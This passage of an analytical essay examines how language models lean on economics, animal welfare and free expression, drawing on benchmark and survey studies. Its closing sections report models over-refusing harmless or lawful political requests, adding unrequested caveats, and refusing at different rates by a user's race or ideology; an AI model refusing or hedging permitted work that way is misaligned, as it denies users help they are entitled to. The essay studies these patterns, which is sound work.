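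Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, tried to find out which economic outcomes models care about. He asked GPT-4o mini to play a minister or central banker and to rate a proposed policy from 0 to 100, given forecasts of its effects. By varying seven forecasts across 640 scenarios, he could estimate how much each one mattered:

| Forecast | Change in the model's rating |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
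| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| Higher inequality | −14.3 |
| Greater risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| Higher public debt | −9.0 |
| Higher inflation | −7.1 |
| Higher growth | +2.9 |

Four other models gave broadly similar results for a spending package. Chupilkin describes the priorities as left of centre. That is reasonable for inequality and the environment but less so for unemployment and bank failures, which worry conservatives too. The ranking also depends on the size of the changes he chose. A forecast of a deep recession would presumably have mattered more than a difference of 1.5 percentage points in growth. Developers have since replaced all five models.

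An ideological lean can also affect a model's predictions about facts. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues asked 20 models to predict the results of 878 findings from leading economics and finance journals. On each finding, supporters of free markets and supporters of intervention would predict different results, and the published evidence agreed with one side. For example, supporters of free markets tend to expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention expect employment not to fall.

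On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the evidence supported the interventionist prediction and 59.8% when it supported the market prediction. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate in the interventionist cases. The gap was largest on health care (20.2 percentage points) and welfare (14.7), and almost absent on trade (1.0). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when the evidence supported the market prediction.

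Ideology may not fully explain the gap in accuracy. The interventionist prediction was correct for 58% of the findings, and when models chose one of the two predictions, they chose the interventionist one 59.5% of the time. A forecaster with no politics who had learned that interventionist predictions are right more often would also do better on the findings that support them. The gap remained when the researchers matched findings by difficulty, but matching doesn't rule out this explanation.

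### Economists, graduates and the public

Economists disagree with the public on several of these subjects, which helps to show which of the two groups models resemble. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls a panel of prominent economists. In 2012, 81% of its American panel disagreed that rent limits had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing, and only 2% agreed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) lists the belief that rent control has these benefits as an economic misconception. When President Biden proposed a 5% cap on annual rent increases by corporate landlords, the center's median panelist disagreed that it would make middle-income Americans substantially better off. Rent caps often do well in opinion polls, although Californians voted against expanding rent control in 2018, 2020 and 2024.

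The economists almost unanimously favored freer trade in 2012, but they were divided on the minimum wage. In 2013, about a third agreed that raising the federal minimum to $9 an hour would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and about a third disagreed. Most Americans support a higher minimum wage. A model that also supports one matches public opinion and doesn't contradict any consensus among economists.

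In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) asked 15 models 885 questions that the Clark Center had put to economists. The best models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2, chose the economists' most common answer about 64% of the time, while Grok 4.1 chose it 45% of the time. Models did worse on questions that divided the economists. Thirteen of the 15 agreed more readily with market-oriented economists than with interventionist ones.

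Gürdal and Torul told the models to answer as expert academic economists, so their results show how models represent the profession and need not contradict the evidence that the models themselves lean left. A user who asks for an economist's view of rent control may get a more market-friendly answer than one who asks whether rent control is fair. On health, education and welfare, the models chose "agree" 72% of the time and the economists 40%. Part of that gap is an artifact, because many economists chose "strongly agree" and the models almost never did.

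Graduates resemble the models less on economic issues than on social ones. Surveys have generally found that graduates favor free trade more than other people do, as do economists and probably the models. In Chupilkin's study, GPT-4o mini gave trade liberalisation its highest average rating. But in many countries graduates have supported redistribution less than other people, perhaps because they expect to pay for it. That gap has narrowed in the United States as graduates have moved toward the Democrats. Caughey and colleagues could not include education in their scales because surveys measured it in different ways, so there is no comparable series for Europe.

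Redistribution helps identify the source of a model's value skew, because measured public support for it has not risen over the long run and graduates as a whole have not been its strongest supporters. If models favor it more than the public does, the most likely source is a narrower group, such as left-leaning academics, journalists and other people who write about politics.

### Can equal concern justify an economic lean?

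A defender can concede that opinion on taxes has not moved in a clear direction and still appeal to moral history. On this argument, the principle that everyone's interests matter equally has spread over the centuries, and redistribution follows from it. The public may not have worked out the implications yet, just as many people who believed in equality in 1800 did not apply it to women.

There is a serious argument for moving from equality to redistribution. An extra $1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists often represent this by measuring well-being as the logarithm of income. On that measure, if someone with $200,000 gives $1,000 to someone with $20,000, the recipient gains about ten times what the giver loses. Even if half the money is lost to administration and weaker incentives to work, the gain is still about five times the loss. John Rawls reached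 a related conclusion in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) without adding up well-being. He argued that people who did not know what place they would have in society would accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off.

However, other people who accept moral equality oppose redistributive taxation. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that respecting people equally means leaving them what they have fairly earned, and he compared taxes on earnings to forced labor. Huemer, whose argument from moral history the defender borrows, holds that governments have no special right to coerce people, which would rule out most redistributive taxation. His broad liberalism gives reasons both for and against such taxes, though it is clearly against slavery and torture.

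The principle of equal concern also applies across national borders. An American with $20,000 a year is well off by world standards, so the principle may support open trade with poor countries or foreign aid more strongly than a larger welfare state at home. A model that favored generous benefits for its users' compatriots and tariffs on imports from poorer countries would be applying the principle very selectively.

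The argument is most convincing for a basic safety net. Public support for the old, the sick and the unemployed has lasted through many changes of government, and people defend it on grounds of equality, security and even efficiency. A model's support for it arguably follows something like a long-run trend, although the evidence for that trend comes mostly from institutions. The trend doesn't extend to a particular top tax rate or minimum wage, which depend on factual questions about how people respond. If economists are right that rent caps reduce the supply of affordable housing, then equal concern for poor tenants is a reason to oppose the caps.

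## Animals and the expanding moral circle

The principle of equal concern may extend to animals. Most people think torturing a dog is wrong mainly because of the dog's pain and only secondarily because of the owner's loss, and pigs feel pain too. In most of the available tests, models treat farming and eating animals as normal, much as the public does. If people have been extending moral concern to more and more beings for centuries, a defender of model values would instead expect models to be ahead of the public on farm animals, as they are on the death penalty.

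### The expanding-circle thesis

In 1869, the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote in *History of European Morals From Augustus to Charlemagne* that benevolent feelings begin with the family and spread to a class, a nation, a group of nations and all of humanity, before changing how people treat animals. The philosopher Peter Singer took up this idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) and argued that the expansion happens because people who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another. "Because it suits me" persuades nobody else, so they look for reasons that hold from anyone's point of view. Once they accept that their own interests count no more than a neighbor's, they need a reason to discount the interests of foreigners, and later those of animals, and Singer thinks there is no good reason to do so.

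In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer attacked *speciesism*, the practice of giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. He argues that a pig's pain matters as much as similar pain in a human. This doesn't require treating pigs and humans identically, since a pig wouldn't benefit from the right to vote.

This goes further than Huemer's claim about liberalism. His definition concerns the equality of persons, and most people don't regard a chicken as a person. But he also counts opposition to gratuitous violence as part of liberalism, and killing animals for food is arguably gratuitous when people can eat well without meat. He defends vegetarianism in *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism* (2019).

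### Attitudes, laws and conduct

The law has moved roughly as Lecky would have expected. Britain passed an act against cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822 and outlawed bull-baiting and cockfighting in 1835. It banned fur farming in 2000, and about twenty European countries now ban it too. The European Union has banned barren battery cages for hens since 2012. In 2018, 63% of California voters supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from closely confined animals.

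These laws protect some animals much better than others. The American federal law on humane slaughter doesn't cover chickens, which make up the great majority of the land animals Americans eat. Bans have also been easier to pass when few people had to give anything up. Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming by 63% to 37% in 2022, and Denver's voters rejected a ban on slaughterhouses in the city by a similar margin in 2024.

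The worldwide surveys have rarely asked about animals, so the evidence on attitudes is mostly American. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought animals deserve the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation rose from 25% in 2008 to 32% in 2015, or 0.49 log-odds per decade. The share was also 25% in 2003, and measured from then the rise is 0.29 log-odds per decade. Either rate would be in the same range as the worldwide growth in acceptance of divorce or abortion, but both rest on very few polls.

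People's answers can also be far more radical than their behavior. In a 2017 poll by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 47% of respondents supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Yet in Gallup polls, 6% of Americans said they were vegetarian in 1999 and 4% in 2023, so most supporters of a ban apparently eat meat.

World meat production has grown about fivefold since 1961, and the amount per person has roughly doubled. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people now kill more than 70 billion farmed land animals and over 100 billion farmed fish a year. Richer consumers have also turned to chicken, which increases the number of deaths because it takes well over a hundred chickens to produce as much meat as one steer. There are local exceptions, such as Britain, where the average person ate about 17% less meat in 2018–19 than a decade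 earlier, though slightly more poultry.

Attitudes and laws therefore point toward more concern for animals, while conduct has gone the other way. A defender of the thesis can answer that meat eating has grown because incomes have risen, not because people care less about animals. The number of enslaved people in the United States also rose, from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, while opposition to slavery was spreading. This is a fair reply, but most white Americans in 1860 owned no slaves, whereas about 95% of Americans eat meat, so a vote to end meat eating would need the support of many people who eat meat themselves.

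Medical testing on animals may help show whether a language model's values follow the historical trend or the views of graduates. Americans have become less accepting of it, but Pew found in 2018 that people who knew more about science were more likely to favor animal research, and the same may be true of graduates.

### Beings that dropped out of the circle

In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern Branwen objects that modern ethics excludes as many beings as it includes. Ancient societies owed duties to gods, spirits and sacred places, and many people tended their ancestors' graves and feared offending the dead. Modern secular societies have dropped almost all of these duties, and archaeologists display the remains of other people's ancestors. Believers in the expanding circle count each new inclusion as progress, but when a being is excluded, they say it never existed. Branwen argues that the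 thesis therefore assumes its own conclusion.

The obvious reply is that people stopped sacrificing to Apollo because they stopped believing he existed, not because they decided his interests no longer mattered. This explanation works fairly well for gods but less well for ancestors, who certainly existed and often left clear wishes about their property and burial. Someone who ignores those wishes has to hold that the dead can't be harmed, which is a philosophical position rather than a factual discovery.

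Fetuses are an even harder case for the thesis, because nobody doubts that they exist and the dispute is entirely about their moral status. Their legal protection has also risen and fallen. English common law treated abortion leniently before the mother felt movement, many countries imposed strict bans in the nineteenth century, and many have relaxed them since the 1960s. Newborns, by contrast, have gained protection, since several ancient societies tolerated leaving unwanted babies to die and modern societies treat it as a serious crime.

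The history of sacred animals also complicates the claim that concern for animals is new. The Greek historian Diodorus described an Egyptian mob killing a Roman who had killed a cat. But Egyptians also bred and killed enormous numbers of animals to mummify them as offerings, which suggests that they protected cats more for the sake of the gods than for the cats themselves. Today, many Indian states ban cow slaughter, largely for religious reasons. Protecting an animal fits Singer's account only if it involves giving weight to the animal's suffering.

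Branwen's examples make it hard to argue that a single moral circle has widened throughout history. One can still defend the narrower claim that over the last few centuries, people in many countries have given more weight to the suffering of strangers and somewhat more to that of animals.

### What models say about animals

*Speciesist bias in AI* (2022), which Singer wrote with Thilo Hagendorff, Leonie Bossert and Yip Fai Tse, warned that language models learn speciesist biases from their training text, including a tendency to deny that animals have minds. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) reported that OpenAI's GPT models did not reject speciesist practices, though a prompt arguing against speciesism partly changed their answers.

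Jotautaitė and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of models with people. They first gave 17 models 1,003 everyday remarks, such as praise for a pair of buffalo-hide boots, and asked whether each was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. The models labeled 86% of the remarks speciesist but only 34% wrong. The share labeled wrong was 49% for remarks about fur, 38% for hunting, 30% for leather and 28% for meat.

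That order closely follows Western law and custom, which restrict fur the most and meat the least. However, the 34% figure doesn't measure a gap between models and the public, because the researchers didn't test people on the same remarks. A model may also identify a remark as speciesist by definition while rejecting the moral theory behind the word.

The same study compared seven models with people on three psychological tests, with quite different results:

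- On a questionnaire about speciesist attitudes, scored from 1 to 7, Americans averaged about 3.6 and the models between 1.8 and 3.3. The models were therefore less speciesist in what they professed.
- In a dilemma about two sinking boats, the models nearly always saved one human, even when the other boat held 100 dogs or pigs. They favored humans more strongly than American adults did, and far more strongly than children did.
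- When a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental capacities and only one could have a life-saving medicine, people favored the human but every model was indifferent. When the chimpanzee had the greater capacities, five of the seven models favored the chimpanzee.

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. That would reconcile the results, since an ordinary human has greater mental capacities than a pig, but it would also put animals with lesser capacities, such as chickens and fish, at a disadvantage. The models could instead have been responding to whichever attribute the question emphasized.

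The difference between pets and farm animals was clearest in open-ended writing. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, the models generated objections 95% of the time. When it was a pig, cow or chicken, they generated text that went along with the phrase or discussed it neutrally 59% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception, generating objections to 71% of the farm-animal prompts. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

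### Animal welfare in everyday advice

The first AnimalHarmBench (2025) scored models' answers for the risk of encouraging harm to animals. It combined the same general scenarios with every type of animal, so it couldn't include questions about milk or eggs. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, since renamed ANIMA, tests reasoning about animal welfare more broadly. Direct questions may still make models seem more concerned about animals than they are. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* notes that nearly any AI will say it cares about animals, but that models almost never mention the animals used to make a leather jacket unless the user does.

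In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice animal welfare concerns and whether they keep their position under pressure. They ran 1,088 five-turn conversations with each of seven models. A conversation might open with a user asking which anti-bark collar to buy, without mentioning the dog's welfare. The user then asks directly about welfare and pushes back three times, for example by saying that higher standards would ruin farmers. A judge model scored from 0 to 1 how well each model kept to its stated position.

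Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.76, GPT-5.5 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.31. The models' average score was 0.60 for companion animals, 0.52 for wild animals, 0.46 for farmed animals and 0.40 for invertebrates. Models hardly ever mentioned the welfare of sardines before the user did.

The ranking of animals is less reliable than it looks, partly because farm animals tend to appear in conversations about food and cost, where the pressure to give way is strongest. When the researchers changed only the animal and kept the rest of the text the same, scores differed by 0.027 on average, though they usually swapped similar animals, such as a rabbit and a fox. Three human experts also agreed poorly with one another and scored answers 0.27 lower than the judge did. Claude may lead partly because an earlier Claude model wrote the scenarios.

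### What models do when they act for people

Models increasingly make bookings and operate equipment themselves, rather than giving advice and leaving the decision to the user. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings in 13 destinations. For example, a user might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options would include a bullfight, flamenco and a cathedral tour. Choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse than chance, down to 19% for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2.

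Those figures overstate the models' indifference, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful option the best match for the request. A human travel agent might well book the bullfight too, but nobody has yet compared the models with humans. The models avoided harm 17 to 77 percentage points more often when told they worked for a company that favors experiences good for people, animals and places.

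Models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They did better on activities where animal welfare made up more of the public discussion, as measured by searches, news articles and Wikipedia (a rank correlation of 0.58). This is weak evidence because there were only 13 activities, but it fits the idea that models avoid what people already criticise rather than apply a general principle about captivity.

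Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *HarvestBench*, put nine models in charge of tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it and use no extra fuel, or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel out of about 200. One version of the instructions told the models that their team's score included their "morality", without defining it or mentioning animals, and another version left morality out.

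| Model | Animals run over, morality mentioned | Animals run over, morality left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. With the moral instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that a moral agent would spare a pig, but without it, the model called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". It was partly repeating the game's rules, and many people run over animals in video games without thinking about it. Even so, the result suggests that the models' concern for animals depends heavily on someone raising morality. That concern was fragile even with the moral instruction, since adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Gemini's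 rate of hitting animals from about 4% to 39%.

All nine models ran over wild animals more often than farmed ones, and boars more often than pigs. This seems to contradict Luong and colleagues, who found that farmed animals fared worse than wild ones. The most likely explanation is that a pig on a farm belongs to somebody. Models treat a dog as a companion, a pig in a recipe as food and a pig in a field as property, so how they treat an animal depends on its usefulness to people. Singer's principle would make the animal's capacity to suffer decisive in all three cases.

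### Developers' guidelines and the training text

Anthropic lists the "welfare of animals and of all sentient beings" among the values that Claude should weigh, in no particular order, alongside privacy, education and the rule of law. It also treats harm to non-human beings as a reason against an action. Its guidelines don't specify how much a pig's suffering should count against a user's wish for a bacon recipe. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since revised, gave the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". That goal allows concern for animals but doesn't require it. According to Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists risks to non-human welfare among its systemic risks.

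Small changes in training can shift a model's attitude to animals. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked compassion for animals with being a good AI assistant. The model scored 77% on ANIMA, compared with 40% for a version trained on compassionate answers to questions. The comparison is uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that even the wording of training passages can change a small model's stance on animal welfare.

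These experiments support the critic's claim that models' values depend on the choice of text. They also mean that a developer could move models toward or away from Singer's view with fairly little effort.

### Are models behind the trend?

Models appear to profess somewhat more concern for animals than the public does. They are less speciesist than Americans on the questionnaire, and they condemn more than a quarter of remarks about meat, though few people are vegetarians. Their views still fall well short of Singer's position, and probably short of moral philosophers' too. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about 45% said that eating meat is wrong in ordinary circumstances. In the boat dilemma, however, models favored humans over animals more than people did.

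Practical help is harder to interpret. A model that gives someone a recipe for roast chicken may be respecting that person's choice, as a vegetarian librarian would when lending out a cookbook. Luong and colleagues say they don't want a model to lecture a user who asks how to season chicken soup. A fairer test of the models' own stance would be to ask them Gallup's question about animal rights many times. If support among Americans kept rising at the rates above, between about 49% and 62% would favor equal protection from harm for animals by 2040, and a model 25 years ahead of the 2015 poll would agree in about that share of its answers.

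The evidence so far fits a simple account of the skew, in which models learn the opinions of the people who write and select their training text. Those people came to accept homosexuality early, so models look progressive on that issue, but most educated writers still eat meat, so models treat eating meat as normal. If the skew came from a general ability to detect moral truth, and Singer is right about animals, models should classify factory farming as wrong as readily as they do segregation.

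A defender can answer that even a reliable process makes progress slowly. Huemer credits moral improvement to reformers who are slightly better than their contemporaries, and models could be slightly better too. But the defender must then concede that models may share some of the serious moral errors of their time, which makes agreement with them less reassuring on other subjects. In *Why current language models should align*, Animal Ethics worries that models trained to match dominant preferences will entrench the present treatment of animals. Anima International notes in *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* that American campaigners in 1935 were concerned with beaten horses, strays and vivisection while farmers were starting to move hens into battery cages. A model trained on even the most compassionate opinions of that year might have produced little criticism of the cages.

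Anyone who says that models lag behind, though, is assuming that the circle will expand to include farm animals and that it should. The past inclusion of slaves, women and foreigners doesn't establish that pigs resemble them in the way that matters, even if listing them together makes including pigs look like the natural next step. Nor does it show where the expansion should stop. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* asks how much weight is appropriate and for which animals, and people who reject speciesism disagree about the answer. Luong and colleagues found that models defended shrimp less firmly than any other animal tested. This may be a moral blind spot or roughly the right response to an animal whose capacity to suffer is still uncertain.

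## Free expression and models' refusals

A model's values may show in what it declines to write as well as in the opinions it gives. Liberals have long held that people should be free to express views that others find false or offensive, and the law in many countries has moved toward that principle. A model that won't draft a lawful speech or a satirical poem may be out of step with that trend, depending on the subject and the reason for the refusal.

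### Mill's arguments

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic liberal case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may coerce a person, by law or by the pressure of public opinion, only to prevent harm to others. Other people may advise him or plead with him for his own good, but they may not force him. Mill applied the rule only to adults and excluded whole societies that he considered backward.

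He gave four arguments for free expression:

1. A suppressed opinion may be true, and anyone who denies this assumes that they can't be wrong.
2. A false opinion often contains a part of the truth that the prevailing opinion lacks.
3. Even if the prevailing opinion is the whole truth, people who never have to defend it hold it as a prejudice and don't understand the reasons for it.
4. In time they may lose its meaning too, and repeat words that no longer affect how they live.

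Mill thought the state could restrict speech when it was likely to cause harm. He held that a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The opinion is equally offensive to corn dealers in both cases, so the difference is the likely harm.

The first argument also matters to Huemer's account of moral history. He credits moral improvement to reformers who shift public opinion, which they can do only if people can hear them. Several Southern states banned abolitionist writing in the 1830s, when most of their white citizens thought the abolitionists were dangerously wrong.

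### From licensing to protected speech

English printers needed official permission to publish until Parliament let the Licensing Act lapse in 1695. Two years later, Scottish authorities hanged a student, Thomas Aikenhead, for blasphemy. The United States adopted the First Amendment in 1791, but Congress made some criticism of the government a crime seven years later. American law reached roughly its present position in 1969, when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. It ruled that the state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend to cause it immediately and are likely to succeed. England and Wales abolished the offence of blasphemy in 2008, and Irish voters removed it from their constitution in 2018.

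The trend is much less clear for speech that insults minorities. In 1965 Britain made it a crime to stir up racial hatred, and many other democracies have similar laws. Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017 but banned the public mistreatment of holy books in 2023. Many governments still protect themselves from criticism. UNESCO figures cited in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) show that defamation is a crime in 160 countries, though many rarely enforce the law.

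### Which speakers Americans tolerate

Public opinion in the United States has followed a similar pattern. The General Social Survey asks whether people with various unpopular views should be allowed to give a speech in the respondent's community, teach in a college, or have their book in the public library. According to Heterodox Academy, an association of academics that promotes open debate, the survey first asked about gay people in 1973. About six in ten Americans would have let a gay person give a speech that year, and almost nine in ten would by the late 2010s.

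Chong, Citrin and Levy's *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States* combines answers to the three questions into a score for each kind of speaker, from 0 (fully intolerant) to 1 (fully tolerant). The table gives the average scores. The change rates and education gaps are calculated as if each score were a share of tolerant answers.

| Speaker | Score in 1976 | Score in 2018 | Change rate (log-odds per decade) | Education gap, 1976 | Education gap, 2018 |
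|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communists and atheists | 0.55 | 0.73 | +0.19 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Advocates of military rule | 0.51 | 0.70 | +0.19 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| People who think black people are inferior | 0.56 | 0.54 | −0.02 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Tolerance of racist speakers rose along with the rest until about 1990, levelled off, and began to fall in the early 2000s. Among graduates, the score for racist speakers fell from 0.84 to 0.61, while among other people it hardly changed. Graduates born before the baby boom were much more tolerant of racists than non-graduates of the same age, but millennial graduates are no more tolerant than non-graduates their age. Comparisons after 2018 are harder because the survey moved mostly online in 2021 and has since mixed online and in-person interviews.

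The increase in tolerance may be smaller than it looks. In the strict sense, people tolerate a speaker only if they dislike what the speaker stands for, and most Americans no longer fear communists or disapprove of gay people. Heterodox Academy suggests the average may have risen because views of these groups changed, not because people became more willing to hear controversial speakers in general. The figures for advocates of military rule are better evidence of whether tolerance has grown, since few Americans have come to favor military rule.

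Chong and colleagues explain the exception for racist speech as a conflict between two liberal values. In older generations, supporters of racial equality were more willing than others to let a racist speak, but among younger people they are less willing. In a 2021 survey experiment, liberals scored 0.65 for tolerance of both left-wing and right-wing speech on non-racial subjects, but 0.44 for speech that demeans minorities. Conservatives scored 0.73 for speech that demeans minorities and 0.46 for left-wing speech. Intolerance of disliked speech is therefore common on both sides, and *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era* lists book bans and limits on what schools may teach among the pressures from the right.

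Given these results, a model's tolerance of racist speakers might help identify whose views it reflects. A model that exaggerated the views of graduates in general would be slightly more tolerant of them than the public is, while one that had learned from young liberals would be less tolerant. However, the survey questions are about whether other people should be free to speak, and someone who would let a racist give a speech might still refuse to write it. Refusal rates therefore can't replace a model's own answers to the survey questions.

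### How often models refuse political requests

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested six chatbots for *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023). Most of them refused more than 40% of the prompts, and they would often argue one side of a question but not the other, according to findings quoted by the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The think tank's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) found that outright refusals had become rare.

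Other tests agree that refusals of ordinary political requests have fallen. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and the newer GPT-5 only 1.2%. Anthropic's own political tests show a similar decline between recent Claude models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares five more recent models on requests for one side of a political argument:

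| Model | Refused | Added caveats or counterarguments nobody had requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 30% |

Unrequested counterarguments are now much more common than refusals. Mill wanted people to hear the other side, so it is not clear that his followers should object to them. But someone preparing for a debate has usually asked for one side on purpose and can ask for the other later. The Future of Free Speech also found modest evidence of models arguing against the request. It thinks companies' design choices play a decisive role in such responses, because the models' training data probably differ little.

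Models refuse much more often when the request is offensive. SpeechMap's *xAI loses top spot on lab leaderboard to Mistral AI* describes a volunteer project that asks models to write contentious speech and counts how often they fully comply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 29% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.5 with 51%. Grok 4.20 complied with 98% when it reasoned before answering but only 63% when it didn't. Grok refuses the most in another test but almost never in this one when it reasons first. The tests use different models and prompts, so no single figure can describe how restrictive a company's models are.

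SpeechMap's scores also depend on which model judges the replies. When the project replaced GPT-4o with Grok 4.1 Fast as its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by about six points. Grok's developer, xAI, competes with the makers of other models Grok judges, which could bias the scores. However, the average score across 269 models hardly changed, and most of the judgements that differed concerned evasive answers that are hard to classify.

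### Refusals that vary with the subject or the user

Whether a model refuses a political request can depend a good deal on which government the request is about. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and limericks criticising leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of requests about five places where people can criticise the authorities freely, such as Chile and Britain, and 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia.

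The averages hide large differences between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter for both groups of countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% for the freer countries and 59% for the less free ones. Claude wrote a flyer against Donald Trump all five times it was asked, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping in five requests. It explained one refusal by saying that it couldn't criticise Xi "or any other political leader".

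The requests came from Australia, where no law forbids mocking the king of Thailand. The Oversight Board worries that models are extending restrictive laws to people who don't live under them. But its test covered only two kinds of request and ten places, and it can't show what caused the difference. Protest is more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Chile, and models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, so part of the difference may reflect concern for protesters' safety.

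Some models refuse a question about an international conflict but answer it when the countries are swapped. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested both versions of such questions and found that Qwen3.5-122B fully refused one version but not the other in 18% of cases, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 3.8%. A user who asked only one version would have no way of noticing the difference.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on who is asking. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added a short biography of the user to political questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9% of them and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. For two Llama models, the refusal rate varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's stated ideology or race, but by only 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education. Refusing users at different rates depending on their race is hard to defend on any liberal principle, whether or not the refusals themselves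 are reasonable.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal is when a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 safe questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. OR-Bench (2024) extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

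Models still refuse some harmless requests. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models by asking them to rewrite hateful posts in polite language, which removes the hatred. They refused 2.7% to 32.5% of the requests, depending on the model and the dataset. Refusals were most common for the dataset that named the most social groups, so the models were probably reacting to the words in the posts and overlooking the request. Some of the models, including GPT-3.5, are old, and newer ones may do better.

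Over-refusal of mainstream political requests has clearly fallen. The record on offensive but lawful speech is mixed, and the differences between companies are larger than any general improvement.

### Developers' current rules

In their stated policies, the leading developers agree with much of Mill's case for free expression. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published in February 2025, the company explicitly committed itself to "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

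OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. These two values can conflict when a user requests an inflammatory speech.

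The new version of the Model Spec addresses paternalism directly. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its example of a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's actual decision. This is close to Mill's distinction between pleading with a person and forcing him.

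Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples are too easy to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. He also notes that the highest-ranking rules now put more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". That could matter for political speech, because a model has to determine which country's law applies when someone in Sydney asks for a poem about the Thai king.

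Anthropic's guidelines for Claude warn against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, and against adding needless caveats or moral lectures. Claude's low scores on SpeechMap may mean that training hasn't made it follow these guidelines, or that Anthropic considers many of the test's requests unreasonable. The Oversight Board says xAI's published policy aims to "maximize" user control. Grok's scores mostly fit that aim.

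### What a refusal may express

A refusal can reflect a moral view about speech, for example that nobody should mock a religion even if no harm follows. It can also reflect a company's caution about lawsuits, governments or bad publicity, or a judgement that the text would be dangerous. The long-run trend could support or count against the moral view, but it can't show that a company's fear of bad publicity is justified or that a particular text would lead to violence.

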